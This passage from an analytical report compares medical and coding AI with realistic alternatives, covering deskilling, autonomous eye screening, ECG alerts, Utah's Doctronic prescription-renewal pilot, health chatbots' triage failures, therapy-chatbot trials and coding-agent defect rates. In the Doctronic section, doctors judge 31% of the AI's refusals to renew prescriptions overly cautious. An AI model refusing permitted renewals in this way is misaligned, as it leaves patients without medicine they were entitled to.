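A rough calculation shows how much a decline could matter. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points in adenoma detection across 20 randomised trials. If doctors gain 8.1 points whenever the AI is on and lose 6 points whenever it is off, overall detection rises only when the AI is on for at least 43% of colonoscopies. But if detection in those trials' control groups had already fallen by 6 points, the gain over the old baseline is only 2.1 points, and the AI has to be on for at least 74%.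 A hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms would see overall detection rise in the first case and fall in the second. The Norwegian results make a permanent 6-point loss doubtful, but a lapse that lasts only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI would be enough to produce this result.

The fallback for an AI outage can get worse even if no radiologist's skill declines. If a screening programme uses MASAI's 44% reduction in reading workload to employ fewer radiologists, it won't have enough of them to return to double reading during an outage. It would have to delay scans or let one person read them without AI, and MASAI tested neither.

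Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform unaided. These would show a decline before an outage did, but if they used real patients, some people would be examined without an aid that might have found their cancer.

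## Medical AI doing tasks no clinician did before

Some medical AI does tasks that nobody would otherwise have done for many of its patients, unlike AI that helps to read mammograms. Comparing it with a clinician can understate the benefit, because these patients had no clinician to do the task. The comparison can also miss harm to patients who would have been better off if the task had not been done.

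### Eye screening in ordinary clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before patients notice anything wrong, so doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations, but many never go. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system in any specialty to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the maker's claim that over 1,000 clinics have it.

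The FDA based its decision on the trial that Abràmoff and colleagues describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinal disease. The researchers compared the software with graders at a specialist centre in Wisconsin, not with the clinics' own doctors. The graders had wider photographs of each eye and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. The AI flagged 87.2% of the people who had more than mild disease (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its *specificity*). Both figures exceeded the minimums the researchers had set beforehand, 85% and 82.5%. Makers still use this kind of comparison. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a newer system against experts at a reading centre.

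By that standard, set by a team of graders in Wisconsin, the AI misses about one case in eight. For most patients who skip their eye examination, the more realistic alternative to the AI is a referral to an eye doctor. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. The trial randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes clinic either to an AI examination on the spot or to a referral with an explanation of why the examination mattered. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

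People in the AI group still had to see an eye doctor if the software flagged them, and 64% of those flagged did. Follow-up rates were lower in other studies. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* lists an American study in which 35.5% of patients attended within three months of AI-assisted screening, compared with 12% without AI. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5% of people went for follow-up when they got the AI's result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human to grade the images.

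The usual attendance rate also varies. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* mentions a paediatric setting where AI raised screening from 49% to 95%. The table below shows how much these rates matter for 1,000 hypothetical young people with the disease, assuming that eye doctors never miss it and that the AI is as sensitive as it was in adults.

| | Examined | Disease detected | Seen by an eye doctor |
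|---|---|---|---|
| Referral, 22% attend | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Referral, 49% attend | 490 | 490 | 490 |
| AI, 64% of those flagged attend | 1,000 | 872 | 558 |
| AI, 35.5% of those flagged attend | 1,000 | 872 | 310 |

According to the randomised trial's figures, the AI gets two and a half times as many patients to an eye doctor as referral does, even though the eye doctor is more accurate. But if half of the patients would have seen an eye doctor without the AI, and only a third of those it flags follow up, the AI does worse than referral, although its accuracy is the same. A patient who would have seen an eye doctor may also be worse off having the AI examination instead, since a doctor may notice glaucoma or other conditions that this software doesn't look for.

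The AI flagged 25 of the 81 people in its group. The workshop report gives prevalences of 3% to 6% for young people with type 1 diabetes and 9% to 14% for those with early type 2, so even at 14% only about 11 of the 81 would have had retinal disease. More than half of the flags were probably false alarms. False alarms matter less here because they lead to an eye examination that the patient was supposed to have anyway. The trial didn't measure whether anyone kept more of their sight.

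### Searching for disease nobody suspected

False alarms do more damage when the patient had no reason to be tested. In *opportunistic screening*, software takes a scan or electrocardiogram (ECG) done for one reason and searches it for signs of something else. For example, a chest scan ordered for pneumonia may show calcium in the heart's arteries, and an ECG recorded before an operation may contain signs of a weak heart. Developers usually test such software on stored scans and ECGs from patients whose diagnosis is known, which shows how well it reads them, but in practice the alternative to using the software is often that nobody looks for these signs.

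Suppose a hospital records ECGs from 100,000 people a year. Doctors suspect a certain heart disease in 2,000 of them, and 20% of these have it. Among the other 98,000, 0.5% have it. A doctor reading the traces has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, while the AI manages 90% and 95%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | People with the disease | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
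| Doctor reads the 2,000 suspected cases | 400 | 320 | 240 |
| AI reads the same 2,000 | 400 | 360 | 80 |
| AI reads the other 98,000 | 490 | 441 | 4,876 |

The AI is clearly better than the doctor on the same patients. But if the hospital runs it on everyone, false alarms rise from 240 to almost 5,000, even though the AI is only a third as likely as the doctor to flag a healthy person. Among people not suspected of having the disease, the healthy outnumber the sick by 199 to 1, so only 8% of those the AI flags have it. Raising the AI's specificity to 99% would still leave 975 false alarms in this group for 441 cases found.

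The harm from false alarms depends on the follow-up tests. Suppose everyone flagged has a harmless ultrasound, but it leaves doctors unsure about one false alarm in ten, and these people then have a catheter threaded into the arteries of the heart. About 490 people without the disease would undergo this invasive procedure. If one in a hundred procedures causes a serious complication, the search would seriously harm about five of them.

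In return, 441 people get a diagnosis that they would have got later or never. If early treatment saves one in 20 of them from something serious, 22 people benefit and the search looks worthwhile. If it saves only one in 100, because most would have been diagnosed soon enough or had a disease that would never have caused them problems, about four people benefit and five are harmed. The AI's accuracy is the same in both cases, so only a trial that follows patients can show which is true.

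*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao, Rushlow and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 120 clinical teams in American primary care either to see an AI's judgement of whether a patient's heart was pumping weakly or to work without it. All 22,641 patients had an ECG as part of routine care. Over the next 90 days, doctors diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the other group.

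The AI flagged 6% of patients, and about half of those flagged in the AI group had an ultrasound. Since 19.5% of those flagged got the diagnosis, roughly three in five of the ultrasounds found no weak heart. The share of all patients who had an ultrasound was only slightly higher with the AI (19.2% against 18.2%), partly because doctors didn't act on every alert. That meant fewer ultrasounds for false alarms, but it must also have left some weak hearts undiscovered. The trial measured how many patients were diagnosed but not whether the diagnosis helped them.

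Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) did measure deaths, in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. Their software analyzed hospital patients' ECGs and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors got the warnings and 4.3% when they didn't, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 1% to 30%, so the true effect could be very small. The result is encouraging for patients who are already ill and under observation, with doctors nearby to act on a warning. It provides little evidence about searching the records of people who feel well, among whom there are far fewer deaths to prevent.

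### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, a task the law reserves for licensed professionals. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. The AI can renew about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The software checks a national record of dispensed drugs, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

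Doctronic's main evidence was a study comparing its AI with clinicians on 500 past urgent-care appointments held by video or phone. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, a figure Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state.

Agreement on treatment was an easy test to pass, so the 99.2% is not very impressive. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. The two differed in about 95 cases, but their treatment plans differed in only 4. So in at least 91 cases, the AI and the clinician disagreed about what was most likely wrong with the patient but still counted as agreeing on what to do. That may be reasonable in urgent care, where many minor illnesses need the same treatment.

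The urgent care test also covers a different task from prescription renewal. In urgent care, the patient usually describes a new complaint. In a renewal, the patient often feels fine, and the danger is a change they haven't noticed, such as failing kidneys. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that wants the pilot suspended, objects that companies have validated such systems in settings unlike the ones where they now use them.

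The agreement requires a test on real renewals, in three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. These steps are sensible, but the samples are small. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000.

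The later checks could easily miss a rare error. If the AI made 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them were dangerous, a 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including at least one.

### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720. The first doctor would question about 65 of those, and about 22 would get neither doctor's approval.

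The second review can only raise the agreement rate, because a second doctor apparently looked only at renewals the first had questioned. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Most importantly, they used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether each renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to ask something, or the patient forgot to mention it, the doctor might approve the renewal too, and the mistake would count as agreement.

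Doctors thought 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were overly cautious. One of the founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the doctors had measured the agreement rate of the system before any such change.

About three months into the pilot, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, so its record covers only renewals that a doctor checked. Utah has meanwhile approved other companies. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) covers one authorised in October, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists four companies and two large health systems that have signed on.

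### The doctors' objections and the ordinary alternative

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned about only after it started. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection only for the first phase, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

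The board's description of a refill is also rather generous to doctors. The state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a clinician covering for a colleague often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. In most states, pharmacists can already extend many prescriptions in an emergency based on dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so for some of them the alternative to an AI refill may be running out of medicine. But according to the memorandum, precise data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are scarce, so nobody can say whether the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do at this task.

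The same memorandum concedes that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, but the AI may have only the dispensing record and the patient's answers. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the drug list and adding questions, laboratory tests and doctors' visits for several blood thinners. Clinical experts had vetted the list before launch but missed risks that other doctors noticed within months.

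The state also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause disclaiming liability for malpractice. But the maker of the eye-screening system accepts liability in its contracts.

### When renewals become easier to get

Agreement on past cases predicts safety only if future patients resemble past ones, and making renewals easier will probably change who asks for them. Some doctors refuse to renew a drug until the patient has a blood test or check-up. A patient who wants neither has a good reason to try the AI. The dispensing record may not show the doctor's refusal, since a prescription can still look active there after a doctor has stopped it.

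An AI's rate of agreement with doctors might reveal little about how many unsafe renewals it makes, as another invented example shows. Suppose 1% of 1,000 renewal requests should be refused, and the AI catches 80% of these and approves everything else. It makes 2 unsafe renewals and agrees with a careful doctor 99.8% of the time. Now suppose easy access triples the requests to 3,000, and 5% of them should be refused. The AI still catches 80%, but it makes 30 unsafe renewals, 15 times as many as before, while its agreement rate falls only to 99%.

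Whether those 30 renewals add harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. A busy clinician might have approved some of them too. Some patients would have abruptly stopped taking a drug, which can be more dangerous than continuing it without a blood test. Others would have seen a doctor who changed the treatment.

Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. The American College of Physicians (2026) warns that a refill request can reveal a worsening condition, and that the AI's rate of agreement with doctors doesn't establish safety on its own. Utah's rules reduce this risk by limiting how many times a patient can renew each drug without seeing a clinician. The limit matters more here than the agreement rate, because a renewal that every doctor would approve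 can still delay a visit where a doctor would have found another problem.

The possible benefit is also large. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. But many of them forget, can't afford the drug or don't want it, and easier renewals won't help them much. Doctronic's other founder told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts", which shows that people like the service, but not how many of them would otherwise have gone without their medicine rather than seen a doctor.

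## Health chatbots used before or instead of a doctor

A doctor is the right comparison for a chatbot only when the user would otherwise have consulted one. Someone who describes a bad headache to ChatGPT at midnight might otherwise have phoned a doctor, searched the web, waited until morning or done nothing. These alternatives matter even more with general chatbots than with automated prescription renewals, because far more people take health questions to a chatbot.

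### Tests against doctors

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had outperformed doctors in a study published in *Science*. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general doctors who could consult textbooks and the internet. On more typical cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

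*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains how the test works, using an earlier version of the system. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Another model grades the final diagnosis against the published one. MAI-DxO makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. It can run on models from several companies, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

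The size of the AI's lead depends on what the doctors were allowed to use. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors without reference materials scored 22%. MAI-DxO solved 3.8 times as many hard cases as those doctors, but 2.3 times as many as doctors who could look things up. The study didn't include specialists, who would normally take over cases like these.

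Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, quotes Dominic King of Microsoft AI on the weakness of older multiple-choice tests: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft's test removes the summary, but the gatekeeper that answers questions about the case is still more helpful than a typical patient. It answers in clinical language, has the full case file, and makes up a plausible test result if the file doesn't contain one. A person at home can't supply a blood count or a scan, and may not know which of their symptoms matter.

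The results are good evidence that AI can work through a well-documented case better than a general doctor working alone. They are much weaker evidence of how well a chatbot does with only the patient's own account. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'.

### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people ask chatbots for medical help. They randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all old models now.

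Each participant read a description of a medical problem as if it were their own. They then chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought might be relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right response for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

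In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69% of conversations with users, well below the 95% they managed alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user began with only part of the necessary information, though seven of those users added more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other explanations. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

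Even more correct answers were lost when users decided which suggestions to believe. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Users named about 1.3, 39% of them correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. A relevant condition appeared in only about half as many final answers as conversations. If the models had mentioned one in every conversation and users had kept it at the same rate, about 50% of users would have answered correctly, not much better than the control group.

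A doctor deals with both problems by asking about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned and then recommending what to do, instead of offering a list. Newer chatbots may do this better, but a higher score on complete cases wouldn't show it. Bean and colleagues also ran the test with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on each scenario didn't predict how real people had done. This is a reason to be cautious about MAI-DxO's scores, since its gatekeeper is also a language model.

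The experiment has limits. The participants weren't ill, and a frightened person might take more or less care over the conversation. They also had a written description of the symptoms, whereas a real patient has to notice them first. The control group's alternative has changed since 2024, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links, so comparing a chatbot with web search increasingly means comparing two AI systems.

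### Missed emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 case descriptions written by doctors. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. Each time, the chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within a day or two, or going to an emergency department.

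The most widely reported result was that in 52% of emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure comes from 64 responses about only two medical problems. A separate check covered four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
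| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 32 | 5 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 128 | 0 |

Across all six problems, the chatbot under-triaged in 17% of its responses. Neither 52% nor 17% can be used to estimate how often it fails in real emergencies, since that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. The asthma result is still serious. In its explanation, the chatbot noted an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then reasoned that this didn't prove immediate danger.

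Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called the study "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in practice. According to Medical Economics, the company argues that people normally have a conversation, in which they can answer follow-up questions and add context. The study's instructions required a single-letter answer and ruled out clarifying questions.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) provides some support for this objection. It repeated part of the test with language models and found that a more natural exchange raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. The models got diabetic ketoacidosis right every time, and having to answer with a letter caused errors in some cases. But Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that their cases were easier than real life in one respect, because doctors had written them clearly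 and completely. Bean's participants often left out information. The forced choice probably made the chatbot look worse than it is, and the clear, complete descriptions made it look better, so the net bias is hard to judge.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which three chatbots answered 150 questions about breathing and lung problems in their own words, without the earlier study's forced choice. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 questions that described emergencies, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These rates, from 8% to 22%, are far below the 88% for asthma in the earlier study, but the two studies used different questions and different OpenAI products. The chatbots still had to answer from a single message.

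None of these results shows whether the chatbots are worse than what people would otherwise have used, because nobody gave the same questions to doctors or to people with a search engine. An older study, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, did include web alternatives, using the cases of 37 emergency patients. The symptom checker Ada gave unsafe advice in 5 cases, WebMD's symptom checker in 7, GPT-4 in 8 and GPT-3.5 in 15. The models are out of date and the sample is tiny, but for many users a symptom checker is a more realistic alternative than a doctor.

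The harm from a chatbot's error also depends on what the person would have done without the advice. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within two days. The advice could kill them if they were about to leave for the hospital. If they had planned only to keep using their inhaler, it might get them to a doctor sooner, though still dangerously late.

### What users report doing

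Surveys give some idea of the alternatives. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 5,660 American adults in late 2025. People who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days could give more than one reason for doing so.

| Reason for asking AI | Share of recent users |
|---|---|
| Wanted answers quickly | 71% |
| Prefer to do research before seeing a doctor | 59% |
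| Prefer to do research after seeing a doctor | 56% |
| Wanted help outside normal hours | 42% |
| Didn't want to pay for a visit | 27% |
| Didn't have time to make an appointment | 21% |
| Couldn't get access to a doctor | 16% |
| Couldn't pay for a visit | 14% |

Most people seem to use chatbots alongside medical care, but a sizeable minority may otherwise get no care at all. Among users in households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

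Gallup also asked recent users whether AI advice had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen", and 14% said yes. This question comes unusually close to asking what users would have done without AI. West Health adds that 84% still saw a provider, but that is probably just the share who answered no, which would include anyone who had never planned to see one.

*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) converts the 14% into 14 million adults. That doesn't fit the survey's other headline figure, that 66 million adults, or 25%, have used AI for health information, because 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. Fourteen million would be 14% of about 100 million people, or 38% of adults.

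The larger base probably comes from the questions about the past 30 days. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives a sample of 2,407 for the question about skipped visits. That is 43% of the people surveyed, so 38% is plausible once Gallup has weighted the answers to match the population. But 38% would mean that more people had used AI for health in the past month than had ever used it. Perhaps the detailed questions reminded people of uses they hadn't counted before, such as reading an AI summary at the top of a search page. Raynes and Maese don't explain the difference, so it seems safer to say that between 9 and 14 million people skipped a visit.

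*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a survey by the health research organisation KFF, has higher numbers because KFF asked a different question. It found that 42% of people who had asked a chatbot about their physical health in the past year, and 58% of those who had asked about their mental health, didn't follow up with a health professional. These shares include people who asked about a blister or a diet and never meant to see a doctor, so they don't measure how many visits chatbots replaced.

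Neither survey shows whether a skipped visit was needed. Someone who stays at home because a chatbot correctly recognised a cold saves time and money, as does the doctor, but someone who stays at home with early pneumonia would give the same survey answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare users' later medical records with those of similar people who didn't ask a chatbot.

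Chatbots may also cause unnecessary doctor visits. In Ramaswamy's test, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of its responses about problems that needed only rest at home, though it never recommended an emergency department for them. One unnecessary appointment does little harm to the patient, but many could lengthen the wait for others. Bean and colleagues found no clear sign that chatbot users chose more urgent care than the control group, but they recommend watching for this as more people use chatbots.

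### Control groups in therapy-chatbot trials

The alternative to a chatbot is especially uncertain for people who want help with their mental health. According to KFF, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, and many of the uninsured presumably couldn't afford a therapist. Researchers testing therapy chatbots in trials have to choose one alternative for the control group, and the result shows only how the chatbot compares with that alternative.

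Suppose people with depression start a trial with an average score of 16 on a symptom scale, where lower is better. After eight weeks, those using a chatbot average 11. The other groups below are possible control groups for the same trial. All the numbers are invented.

| Control group | Average score after eight weeks | Chatbot compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 14 | 3 points better |
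| Mood-diary app | 12 | 1 point better |
| Therapist | 8 | 3 points worse |

The chatbot's users improve by 5 points in every version of the trial, but 2 of those points would have come with time alone. People often enter a trial when they feel particularly bad, so many get better without treatment. A company therefore can't show how much its chatbot helped just by reporting that its users improved.

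A waiting list is the easiest comparison to beat. People who have been promised treatment in two months may put off looking for help elsewhere, which could leave them worse off than if they had never joined the trial. They also know they aren't getting anything yet, while the chatbot group expects to feel better. Such a trial is useful for people who would otherwise have waited, but it can't show that the conversation itself helped.

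Comparing the chatbot with another app, such as a mood diary, gives both groups something to do and some hope of improvement. If the chatbot does better, the difference probably comes from something specific to it. A chatbot that does no better might still be worth having, because the diary may work too.

Comparing the chatbot with a therapist matters most for people who might give up therapy for it. A small trial can easily find "no significant difference" between the two because it has too few people to detect one, so researchers need to decide beforehand how much worse the chatbot's results can acceptably be and then rule out a larger gap. The therapy in the trial may also be better than what a patient could otherwise get, since trials usually provide free sessions without a long wait.

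None of these designs shows how many people would swap a therapist for a chatbot, because the researchers decide which kind of care each person gets. With the invented scores, each person who would otherwise have waited gains 3 points and each person who gives up a therapist loses 3. If every user belongs to one of those two groups, users benefit on average as long as fewer than half have given up a therapist.

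Average scores can also hide failures in rare emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health would show a crisis helpline banner to people with suicidal thoughts. For one patient with a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the symptoms. When the message also included normal laboratory results, the banner appeared in none of 16 responses, although the patient was in just as much danger. An unreliable banner may still be better than none for someone with no other support. But someone who would otherwise have told a therapist loses a listener who is much less likely to be distracted by a normal blood test.

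### The same chatbot with different users

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a new symptom and 2% of them have something that needs prompt treatment. Among people who need prompt treatment, 90% of those who see a clinician get it in time, compared with 70% of those who rely on the chatbot to tell them whether to seek care, 60% of those who search the web, and 30% of those who wait or do nothing.

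| What users would have done without the chatbot | Users | Serious cases | Treated too late without it | Treated too late with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen a clinician, and they still do | 40,000 | 800 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Seen a clinician, but now go only if the chatbot advises it | 15,000 | 300 | 30 | 90 | +60 |
| Searched the web | 25,000 | 500 | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Waited or done nothing | 20,000 | 400 | 280 | 120 | −160 |
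| All users | 100,000 | 2,000 | 590 | 440 | −150 |

Although the chatbot is clearly worse than a clinician, 150 fewer people get treatment too late. Most of the benefit goes to people who would have waited or done nothing. The 60 extra late treatments are among people who could have seen a clinician and would have been safer without the chatbot.

In a country where doctors are cheap and easy to see, the same chatbot could do more harm than good. Suppose that without it, only 10,000 users would have searched the web and 5,000 would have waited, while 40,000 would have seen a clinician but now go only if the chatbot tells them to. The other 45,000 see a clinician anyway. The chatbot then prevents 60 late treatments and causes 160, a net increase of 100, even though its accuracy is the same.

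The chatbot also adds doctor visits. In the original population, 19,600 of the people who would have waited or done nothing have no serious problem. If the chatbot sends 30% of them to a doctor, they make 5,880 extra visits, or about 37 for each late treatment it prevents in this group. If those visits delay other patients, some of the harm falls on people who never used the chatbot.

A developer could reduce the harm without making the chatbot better at medicine. The chatbot could tell users who were already planning to see a clinician to go anyway. If this persuaded 10,000 of the 15,000 who would have relied on the chatbot instead, the extra late treatments in that group would fall from 60 to 20, and the chatbot would prevent 190 late treatments overall instead of 150.

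## Coding agents and the people who review their work

A coding agent takes a request, such as a bug report, edits the program and tests the result. It then usually submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that somebody should review before merging it into the software. People submit pull requests too, so researchers can compare the defect rates of agents and humans per line of code or per pull request. But agents can produce pull requests much faster than anyone can read them, and a low defect rate doesn't show what happens to the software when reviewers can't keep up.

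### Defects per change

Defenders of coding agents often claim that AI-written code has no more defects than human code. Evidence from 2025 roughly supports this, though the result depends on the agent and on what counts as a defect.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the claim. It measures how often merged changes soon needed a fix, using 2,012 agent and 4,063 human pull requests from popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.7% of the agents' changes and 2.3% of the humans' had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the mistake also wrote the fix about 70% of the time, so some of the difference may come from how easy it is to ask an agent for another change.

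Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked instead for signs that developers had undone a change within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. Three other agents were close to the human rate. This measure is cruder because it counts any later reversal in the pull request's main file, even one that undid somebody else's work. At least 45% of the Codex changes came from projects that weren't in the human sample, so Codex's lower rate may be partly due to easier projects.

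*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by humans, all from Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the humans' to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. In all three studies, people chose which jobs to give the agents and may have chosen the simpler ones.

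Agents have probably improved since then. De Icaza (2026) estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal software now involve AI. He writes that AI-written fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year.

Whether agents or humans appear safer can depend on whether defects are counted per line or per pull request. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that pull requests by undisclosed agents had a median of 302 lines, compared with 71 for those by humans. If both had the same number of defects per line, a typical agent pull request would have more than four times as many defects as a human one.

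A count of defects also treats trivial and dangerous ones alike. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used automatic checkers and found more defects in human-written Python than in code from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but fewer than in code from Qwen. Many of the AI defects were harmless leftovers, such as unused inputs. But Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found more high-risk security weaknesses in AI code, though human code had more problems that make software hard to maintain.

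### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Studies of whole projects can show what studies of individual changes leave out. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) examined 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They identified adopters by a settings file that Cursor users can store with their code. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that lacked the file but used the same programming languages and had been similarly active in the preceding months.

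The researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose warnings grew by 56% in the projects that adopted Cursor and by 20% in similar projects that didn't. The estimated effect would be 30%, because 1.56 is 30% more than 1.20. This method removes trends that affect everyone, but it works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. They followed similar paths before adoption, which makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

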